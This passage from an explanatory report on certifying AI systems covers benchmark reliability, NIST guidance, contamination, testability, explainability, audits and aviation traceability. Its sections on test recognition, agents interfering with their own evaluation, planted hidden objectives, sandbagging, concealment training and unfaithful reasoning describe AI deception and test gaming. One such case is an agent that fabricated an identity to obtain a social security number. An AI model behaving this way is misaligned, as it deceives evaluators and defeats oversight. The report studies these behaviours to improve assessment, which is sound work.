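Human experts also vary in how they score, though they may agree on comparisons. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations by an AI system and by people. The reliability of a single rater was 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement, and averaging two raters raised it to 0.69 to 0.73. Yet all four preferred the AI's consultations, by margins of 0.64 to 2.34 points. If a strict rater marks both sides down equally, the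 comparison stays the same, but the system may miss a fixed pass mark.

Laboratories could reduce this problem by testing a well-known reference model alongside each new system and reporting the difference. Chemists use reference materials in a similar way. An open model would work well because every laboratory could keep an identical copy.

### NIST's guidance and statistical models

In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance for laboratories on choosing an automated benchmark, running it and reporting the results. That July, the international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. It tells laboratories to use separate questions for tuning prompts and for the final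 measurement, and to check automated judges against human verdicts. It also asks them to record the model version, provider and settings, because providers may serve the same model in materially different forms.

The network also advises laboratories to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a faulty set-up like Singapore's. But a laboratory that looks for errors only when its results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. For certification, it should look just as hard for errors when the results match.

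NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Two models can each average 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions even if the first always answers the same 80 correctly and fails the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly.

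If a laboratory repeats the benchmark, the first model will score exactly 80% every time. The second model's score will vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 1.3 points. With 100 new questions of the same kind, the first model's score will also vary by about 4 points, so its repeatability on the old questions doesn't mean it will score exactly 80% on new ones.

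NIST separates these two kinds of variation with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. It tried the method on results from 22 language models. On average, some of the models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the table questions, their answers to the same question were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more from one question to another. The method usually gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions.

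Adding questions from the same benchmark reduces only part of the uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Some models do better on particular benchmarks or with particular scaffolds, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not remove the effect on the ranking.

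Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. An agent that always fails on the same tasks can still be useful if people take over those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

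### Stable measurements instead of identical outputs

Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility for AI as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random numbers and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary conditions that also vary in real use, such as the hardware or the wording of prompts, and report how much the result changes. Providers would declare which components behave randomly and supply a ready-made test environment.

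The Feynman experiment shows the advantage of this definition. The model produced 80 different texts, but every one gave New York as his birthplace, so a test of whether the model knows where he was born would give the same result every time.

Controlled variation would not have exposed the error in the GSM8K results. However often the Singaporean team varied the hardware and random numbers, its program would still have processed the answers incorrectly, and the score would have stayed wrong, at about 90%. A ready-made environment could even hide such an error, because every laboratory would inherit it and get the same wrong score. At least one laboratory should therefore write its own test program from the written method. Controlled variation is a useful addition to comparisons between laboratories, but it can't replace them.

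The definition also needs a limit on how much variation is acceptable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, flags a score when different organisations' figures are more than 5% of the scale apart. With the deviations in the chat assistant example, about 11% of pairs of competent laboratories would exceed this limit by chance. A limit calculated from s_R would be fairer, but estimating s_R requires enough laboratories to test the same systems. Somebody must also choose the variations, and a provider has an interest in choosing mild ones.

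### Public and secret tests

Anyone can check a published test, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or because the questions are on web pages in the training data. The blog post *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a study that built a new set of questions statistically indistinguishable from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across 20 models, scores were up to 16 points higher on the published questions than on the new ones. The post also mentions a model that solved 93.9% of the tasks in one public programming benchmark and 45.9% in a version designed to limit contamination. That gap is weaker evidence of contamination, because the newer tasks are also harder.

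NIST began a voluntary testing programme in July 2026 that uses blind data. According to Defense One (2026), it starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Blind data make memorisation much less likely, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are clear and the answer key is right. Researchers at Princeton University report wrong answers in the key of τ-bench, a public customer-service benchmark. These errors made agents look overconfident on tasks they had in fact solved. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the measured ability to predict failure improved for almost all agents.

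An assessor can get some of the advantages of both publication and secrecy by publishing the method and a few sample questions, letting an independent reviewer examine the rest, and releasing questions once they are no longer used. Testing can also reveal secret questions, because when a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives the questions the first time a laboratory uses them.

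### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The results were repeatable, and any laboratory that followed the official procedure could reproduce them, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road. In ISO 5725 terms, the measurements had good precision but poor trueness, which is the closeness of the average result to an accepted reference value. Comparing results between laboratories cannot reveal such an error, because all the laboratories share it.

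A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to. In the third joint exercise, an agent created a fake identity and applied for a social security number with it, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which agents appeared to recognise the simulation. A model that recognises a test might refuse the same request in real use, or it might behave well in the test and badly outside it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks laboratories to report remarks that suggest a model has recognised a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

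A standard test is easier to reproduce if every laboratory uses the same tools, names and wording, but this also makes it easier for models to recognise the test. Laboratories can make the simulated tools more realistic, as the institutes recommend, or compare results from an obviously artificial version of a task and a realistic one. A difference would be a warning sign, though matching results could also mean that the model recognised both versions. Models can also affect the measurement itself. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents had interfered with their own evaluation. Laboratories therefore have to prevent the tested system from accessing the answer key and the scoring program, and read its logs before they accept a score.

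## Testability and what explainability adds to it

Even a good test method is useless if testers cannot apply it to the system. Testability is the extent to which testers can set a system's inputs and state, observe what it does and reach a verdict. Whether an AI system must also be explainable before it can be certified depends mainly on what the certificate is meant to guarantee. Many people assume that it must, because they think testers have to understand why a system gives its outputs.

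### Control, observation and a verdict

The ideas of controllability and observability come from the mathematical study of systems whose state changes over time, and engineers have also used them to assess electronic hardware. *Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) applied them to software and defined them exactly.

A component is observable if the same input always gives the same output. Freedman's counterexample is a function that multiplies its input by a variable stored elsewhere in the program. If the variable is 0, an input of 3 gives 0. If other code then changes the variable to 2, the same input gives 6. A tester who doesn't know about the variable cannot tell whether either result is wrong.

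A component is controllable if each output its specification allows can be produced by some input. Suppose the specification of a scratch detector lists the verdicts "faulty", "intact" and "ask a person", but no test photograph leads to the third. Either the software cannot give this verdict or the tester hasn't found the right photographs, so nobody knows whether the safeguard works.

Freedman's remedy is to turn hidden variables into inputs that the tester can set, and to narrow the specification to outputs that can occur. He warns that the tested version may then differ from the one in use. The same problem can arise with chat assistants, whose replies can depend on stored memories, search results and hidden instructions from the operator. A laboratory can hold all of these constant during a test, but they will vary when people use the assistant.

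Freedman's definitions do not cover deciding whether a system passes a test. The definition of testability in the glossary of the engineering association IEEE, quoted in Briand (2005), also includes how easily people can establish test criteria for a system and determine whether it meets them. Without agreed criteria, a tester with perfect control can collect outputs but cannot judge whether the system passes.

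A tester doesn't need to understand how a system works to test it. An image-recognition network with fixed weights can be easier to test than an ordinary program with many hidden variables, because the tester can give it any photograph and read the output.

### An opaque classifier and a readable formula

Nobody can explain how the scratch detector's weights relate to scratches, but a laboratory can still test the detector if the factory has specified the machine, camera, lighting and parts, and its inspectors agree on what counts as a scratch. If the detector flags all of 149 scratched parts drawn at random, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of scratched parts.

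Now suppose that a city rates the quality of life in its districts with a formula that anyone can read:

score = 0.4 × green space + 0.3 × schools + 0.3 × safety

A district with 80 points for green space, 50 for schools and 60 for safety scores 65. A tester can confirm that the software calculates this correctly, but can't confirm that 65 is the right score, because residents disagree about what makes a district good to live in. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the district would score 60, and no measurement could show which score is wrong. An assessor could therefore certify that the city applies its published formula, but not that the formula measures quality of life.

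The detector is testable because it has a defined domain and a test oracle. The formula has no oracle, so it is not testable even though it is readable.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can control and observe also depends on what the developer allows. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
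|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen input | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search automatically using outputs alone |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use these probabilities to guide attacks |
| White-box | The weights and all internal signals, with permission to retrain the model | Calculate attacks from the weights, study internal mechanisms, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
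| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check data and methods, aim tests at likely weaknesses |

Black-box access is enough to estimate an error rate from a random sample, but it is much less suited to finding rare failures, because a model has far too many possible inputs to try. It also prevents the tester from examining the system's parts separately. If an assistant refuses to give dangerous instructions, the tester can't tell whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. This matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief gets the model without the filter.

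Testers also need the weights to run verification programs that can prove local robustness. Development records can reveal problems that no output shows, such as data leakage that also affects the test set. Three of Casper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which audits models and stands to gain from wider access, but the table mostly follows from what each technique needs to run.

However, examining a system's internals and records cannot replace testing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice. Auditors get this evidence only if they test the same version that users get, since a company can change the filters, tools or hidden instructions around a model without changing the model itself.

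*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes what auditors of leading AI companies could detect at four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, they query the models for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find glaring gaps in safety measures but cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they spend months with internal documents, interviews and partial access to internals. They can then repeat some of the company's own tests and notice if it reported only the favourable ones. At the third, they have full access over several years and can uncover most concealment. Only the fourth is meant to withstand a company that tries to deceive its auditors. The estimated cost rises from $300,000–600,000 per audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the upper two.

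Most outside evaluators had only black-box access in December 2025, according to the same proposal. Time is often short too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes describing model access, information about the model and evaluation time separately. That makes sense, because a team with no time to build tools for studying the weights can do little with them.

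A company's own staff have the deepest access to its AI systems, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that does not occur in controlled tests.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's outputs in a form people can use. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works. Transparency, in the ISO quality model, is the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned.

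A bank that uses a model to decide on loans can have explainability, interpretability or transparency without the other two. If it tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 less in monthly debt payments, it has explained the decision. If the model consists of five rules on one page, it is interpretable, even if the bank never shows the page to anyone. If the bank publishes the model's error rates and the origin of its data, it is transparent, even if nobody can follow how the model works.

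Schweighofer and colleagues, however, treat explainability and interpretability together, as descriptions of why a model made a prediction and how it works internally. They say that an expert with access to all the weights can trace every step a model takes, just as an engineer can trace every connection on a circuit board. But most people need a simpler description, and for a very large model it is hard to find one that is both comprehensible and accurate.

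Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a trained model. A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered most for a decision. Other methods score the importance of each input, or search for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a network that carry out particular calculations.

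### The argument from unseen inputs

The main argument that certification needs explainability has four steps:

1. A certificate makes a claim about inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Random sampling supports such claims only for the distribution that the tester sampled.
3. To say anything about other inputs, the assessor has to know how the system works.
4. Explanation methods provide this knowledge.

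Sampling supports claims about untested inputs, such as parts that the factory has yet to paint, as long as they come from the same domain as the sample. The argument that certificates concern untested inputs therefore matters only for inputs outside that domain and for those so rare that hardly any turn up in a sample.

Assessors of conventional software can say more about such inputs because they rely on two assumptions, which an expert described in an interview for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), a study on explainable AI (XAI). The "uniformity hypothesis" is that the result of testing one value also holds for similar values. If a program rejects scratches longer than two millimetres, a tester can try 1.9 and 2.1 millimetres and trust the program with the rest. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that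 a program written by a competent person will not fail in completely unpredictable ways. Neither assumption is safe for a trained network, because nobody knows which photographs it treats alike and nobody wrote its decision rules.

Knowing how a system works is one way to make up for this loss, but there are others. A verification program can prove that no permitted change to a photograph will alter the verdict, even if people can't tell from the proof what the network responds to. Another option is to issue a certificate that guarantees less.

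### Restricting the domain and monitoring inputs

An assessor can certify a system for its defined domain only and require the operator to watch for inputs from outside it. Schweighofer and colleagues ask developers to list unusual scenarios, collect test data for each and show that the system recognises each one. The developers must also specify what happens when it does, for example that a person inspects the part.

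If the domain changes gradually, a mathematical limit applies to how much worse the system can get:

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

Here err_p(f) is the average error of model f in the certified domain p, and err_q(f) is its average error in the changed domain q. The distance d(p, q) is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in p and its probability in q. The formula holds for any model, however it works, as long as the right answer for each input stays the same. If the share of red parts rises from 20% to 30% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.1, so the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

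The formula is of little help when every input changes slightly. A new lamp alters all the photographs, so the old and new ones may hardly overlap, and the distance is then close to 1. At that distance, the formula is consistent with the detector working as well as before or failing completely. If engineers knew that the detector responds only to the contrast along a scratch, they could predict that the lamp would make no difference. Otherwise, they have to test again with the new lamp, which is fairly easy for a factory.

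Restricting the domain works well for the scratch detector, because the factory controls what the camera sees and can stop the line. It works much less well for a chat assistant, because users decide what to ask and monitoring may detect an unusual request only after the assistant has answered it. For such systems, knowing the mechanism would be valuable, provided that explanation methods can reveal it.

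### What explanation methods can show

Explanations have exposed models that gave right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses. Heatmaps showed that it relied on a source credit that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the credit, and it reported a horse when they added the credit to a picture of a car. The ordinary test had not revealed this because the test photographs carried the same credit.

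Explanations can make people trust a bad model less. In a 2016 experiment, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the model before they saw which parts of the pictures it used, and 3 did afterwards.

In the horse example, the researchers formed a suspicion from the heatmap and confirmed it by changing the pictures. A heatmap that highlights the horse itself would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might be using the horse's shape, colour or coat texture. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that current methods may reveal when a model uses the wrong features, but cannot establish that it uses the right ones.

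Some explanation methods do not describe the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A heatmap that explains a network should then change a great deal. The heatmaps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and still looked like plausible outlines of the object. Other methods passed the test, but this shows only that their heatmaps depend on the weights, which is a minimal requirement.

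Different methods can also explain the same decision differently, which Fresz and colleagues call the disagreement problem. Suppose a loan model predicts a 20% risk of default for a typical applicant and 70% for one who has missed payments and been in contact with a debt collector. Either fact alone would raise the prediction to 70%. One method scores each fact by how much the prediction changes when only that fact is removed. Both facts score zero, because the remaining one keeps the prediction at 70%.

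The popular method SHAP instead adds the facts in every possible order and averages the increase from each one. The missed payments add 50 points if they come first and nothing if they come second, which gives an average of 25, and the debt collector also gets 25. Both calculations are correct. The zeros show that correcting only one fact would not help the applicant, while SHAP divides responsibility for the high prediction among the facts. A maker who wants to hide the role of missed payments could report the zeros.

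In its audits, TÜV AUSTRIA found that developers read too much into explanations. Some became overconfident because a heatmap highlighted the middle of the object. Others gave users explanations to show how far to trust a prediction, although that requires a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

### Models that are readable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it and would make it unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs.

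One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is secret.

Rudin's proposal doesn't require anyone to trust an explanation method, which is the weakest step of the argument from unseen inputs. An assessor can use the rules to work out the prediction for any defendant, including kinds that were missing from the test. But to measure how often these predictions are wrong, the assessor still needs arrest records, which may partly reflect where the police patrol.

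Readable models work best with tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels is unlikely to find scratches. Many developers don't look for a simpler model even where one might exist. Schweighofer and colleagues report audits in which the developers could not explain why they had chosen a deep neural network, and others in which a few rules written by an expert could have been enough.

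### What certification experts concluded

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and had worked or published on explainable AI or AI certification. The researchers found them through their own professional networks.

The experts fell into two main groups. One expected explanations to play only a minor part in certification, either because performance thresholds would suffice or because explanations of complex systems could never be reliable enough. The other group, many of whom had successfully used explanations to find errors during development, wanted assessors to use them too, as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal proofs. Almost all the experts thought that explainability is not truly measurable, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. If they are right,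 nobody can yet set a threshold for explainability and test it as a quality criterion.

Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and they assume that the evidence is correct. Two experts pointed out that this assumption can fail with explanation methods, which can produce false evidence even if the manufacturer is honest. Either the manufacturer must then guarantee something it cannot know, or the certifier must learn enough about the method to judge its results.

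*AI Certification*, a summary by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber for the 2024 Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments, concludes that explanations can reveal biases but cannot fully establish whether a model is safe to use. The researchers expect certification to rely mainly on examining how developers built the system. The fifteen participants came from the researchers' own networks and may not represent the profession, but their doubts are consistent with the experiments on explanation quality.

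### Audits for planted flaws

For language models, researchers have tested whether seeing the internals helps auditors find flaws. They plant a flaw in a model and have auditors look for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had neither, did not. The training data may have helped as much as the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them, but black-box access was not enough.

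Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

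The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours. Another language model judged whether any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a second model supplying many prompts | 51.6% |
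| Having the model write the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. However, they require the auditor to bypass the usual conversation format, which providers don't always permit. Without a second model to write the prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

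Tools that used the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained from documents with the weaker concealment. With the stronger concealment, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

The agent often failed to use what a tool had found. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A tool that displays internal signals picked up patterns related to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A better auditor might have learned more from the same evidence, so the results reflect this agent's performance with these tools more than the value of internals in general.

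At these success rates, a failed search would be weak evidence for certifying a model as sound. On the hardest group of models, the agent found the planted behaviour in only 22.2% of attempts on average. The experiment also doesn't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was allowed nine wrong guesses.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects the real process

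Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An assessor could use it as an explanation if it mentions what actually led to the answer.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed this answer was right, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

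This happened in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

The figures depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which combined a keyword search with three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor's opinion, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second procedure 97.3%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A certificate could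 not sensibly set a pass mark for such a rate until testers agree on the hints and the judge.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that stated reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Any short account of a long calculation leaves things out, which isn't the same as giving a false reason. This is a fair criticism of calling such models deceptive. But omissions still matter to an assessor, who needs to know which influences change a model's answers in order to predict how it will treat new inputs.

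As with heatmaps, a model's written reasoning is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it is following a leaked answer key, the assessor has something to investigate, but a model may have used the key even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

The assessor also needs to see the reasoning, but many users see only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

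## Traceability of requirements, decisions and measurements

If a certified scratch detector lets a bad part through, the factory needs records to find out what went wrong. Traceability means having an unbroken record that links something to what it came from. The word has three meanings in certification:

- Requirements traceability links each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the test that checks it.
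- Decision traceability links an output to the input, model version, data and settings behind it.
- Metrological traceability links a measured value to a reference through a series of calibrations, each with a known uncertainty.

### From requirement to code in aviation

Aviation has some of the strictest rules on requirements traceability. Authorities in America and Europe accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where it would not affect safety. For levels A to C, developers must be able to trace every requirement to the source code and all source code back to a requirement.

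Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. The links might look like this:

1. The system must warn the crew before a landing with the wheels up.
2. The software must sound a horn within one second if the height is below 150 metres and the wheels are up.
3. A particular function must compare the measured height with 150 and read the wheel sensor.
4. A line of code makes this comparison.
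5. Testers try heights of 149 and 151 metres, with the wheels up and down.

Tracing each requirement to the code that implements it reveals requirements that the programmers forgot, and tracing the code back to the requirements reveals code that nobody asked for. If the tests never run a line of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line doesn't belong in the program.

Aviation companies want to use machine learning for tasks where rules are hard to write. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths. But a network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code about runways. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes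 the problem as a machine-developed low-level design that nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

Developers could try to get around this by declaring the weights to be the low-level requirements. The code that multiplies and adds would then trace perfectly to the weights. But there would still be a gap between the weights and the higher-level requirements, because nobody could say which of those requirements a given weight serves.

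### Learning assurance

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out an alternative called learning assurance in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the runway network, the links would be roughly as follows:

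1. The developers turn the aircraft's operating conditions into ranges that matter to the network, such as image brightness or blur from vibration.
2. They derive requirements for the data, covering its origin, accuracy, labelling and representativeness, and the independence of the test set.
3. They link every dataset to its source data, including all intermediate versions, and show that each processing step is reproducible.
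4. They record the network's design, training settings and training curves, and its results on the test data.
5. They convert the finished model into software for the aircraft's computer and check that this has not harmed its behaviour. The usual software standards apply to this step.
6. They test the installed software against the requirements.

The developers also keep the collected data, the datasets and the data-processing tools under version control. An assessor can then trace the model in the aircraft back to the photographs used to develop it.

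The new links provide weaker evidence than the old ones, because knowing which photographs influenced the weights does not show that the weights meet any requirement.

EASA tries to close this gap with statistics. It asks developers for a limit on G, the difference between a model's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. One such limit is:

G < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

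N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted risk that the limit does not hold, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 5%, the error in operation could be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing this to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks and also allows limits based on a large test set. With a test-set limit, the link between the trained model and its requirements depends on the same kind of sampling as in any other acceptance test.

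Some requirements emerge only during development. For example, engineers might discover that the network needs a minimum image brightness, which no higher-level requirement mentions. EASA calls these derived requirements and wants developers to pass them on to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, so that they can consider what happens when images are too dark, such as at dusk.

The record can also be weak at its start when the data or model comes from outside. For external data, EASA lets developers treat a later stage as the origin, provided they explain how the source was managed until then. For a bought model, developers can rely on the seller's documentation for much of the training evidence. If that documentation is insufficient, they have to meet the training objectives themselves, which may be impossible if the seller won't disclose the data.

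Hardware can also weaken traceability. Flaherty's trade press article *Getting to trust AI* describes a graphics processor with 650 kilobytes of built-in code that strongly affects how it works and that the manufacturer treats as a trade secret. Manufacturers also fix driver errors without telling anyone. Flaherty reports that the current advice for aircraft is to use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose code developers can see and document.

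### The state of the aviation rules

Learning assurance was still guidance in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which would make a general framework part of its regulatory material. The comment period ended in March 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is to adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

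The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may be absent. The second issue excluded models that keep learning in use. Such models would also be hard to trace, because their weights could differ from one flight to the next.

The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and examples are due in mid-2027.

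The first edition will cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes software whose failure could cause a crash. According to SAE International & EUROCAE, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". So although the committee is concerned mainly with the development process, its safety argument relies on measured performance.

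### What a log and a technical file must hold

To reconstruct a decision, an outsider needs a log entry for that decision and a technical file on the version of the system that made it. Bisconti and Galisai propose contents for both, which overlap with EASA's requirements. Applied to the scratch detector, they would include:

| Record | Contents | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry for each part | Part number, time, photograph, camera settings, score, cut-off, verdict, model version, any human correction | Find the decision and run it again |
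| Model file for each version | Weights, code, image processing, software and hardware versions, training settings | Repeat the calculation or the training |
| Data records | Source and label of each photograph, labelling instructions, every later change | Find the examples that shaped the model |
| Test reports | Method, sample, results with their uncertainty, conditions in which they hold | See whether the certificate allowed for such errors |
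| Requirements and change history | Links from hazards to safeguards and tests, reasons for each change, names of those who approved it | Find where a mistake entered the process |

The details a log should include depend on how the system is used. For a system that identifies people from a distance, Bisconti and Galisai want the log to show which datasets the system used to enrol people, the thresholds it applied and who confirmed the match.

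The factory can easily store everything, since 5,000 photographs of two megabytes each take up ten gigabytes a day. Storing everything is harder to justify when the photographs show people, because the log that helps investigators is then also a collection of personal data.

Someone also has to maintain the links between requirements and evidence. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a Swiss project that does this in Jira, a task management program. The project's scheme has 139 objectives with 260 ways of showing compliance. One objective is to define performance metrics, which requires the developer to choose suitable metrics, justify the choice and state the expected results on each dataset. Jira can show that a document is missing, but a link proves only that somebody connected two items, so an assessor still has to read the documents.

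### Tracing one wrong verdict

In an invented example, a customer returns a red part with a scratch that the detector missed. The factory counts scratches longer than two millimetres as faults. A technician measures this one with a calibrated microscope at 3.1 millimetres, with an uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres, so the detector's verdict was wrong.

An engineer uses the part number to find the log entry, which shows that version 7 of the model gave the photograph a score of 0.31. The detector rejects parts only above 0.50. The engineer runs the stored photograph through version 7 again and gets the same score, which makes a temporary computer fault unlikely. Version 6 gives the photograph 0.81, so the detector would have rejected the part with that version. According to the change history, the developers' only change in version 7 was to train it with 4,000 additional photographs from another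 site.

These photographs are now the most likely cause of the difference, but two versions can also differ by chance. The engineer therefore trains the model five times with the new photographs and five times without them. The five scores with the photographs are all below 0.4, and the five without them are all above 0.7.

The data records show that a contractor labelled the new photographs. The contractor's instructions were to ignore scratches shorter than five millimetres, which had been the factory's limit until it tightened the requirement to two. Nobody had linked the instructions to the requirement, so they were not updated when it changed. The model therefore learned from wrong labels to accept scratches between two and five millimetres long.

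The factory can also use the records to limit the damage. The engineer runs version 6 on all the photographs that version 7 accepted and lists the parts that version 6 rejects. Inspectors can start with these parts. Without stored photographs, the factory might have to recall everything that version 7 accepted.

### Agents that call tools

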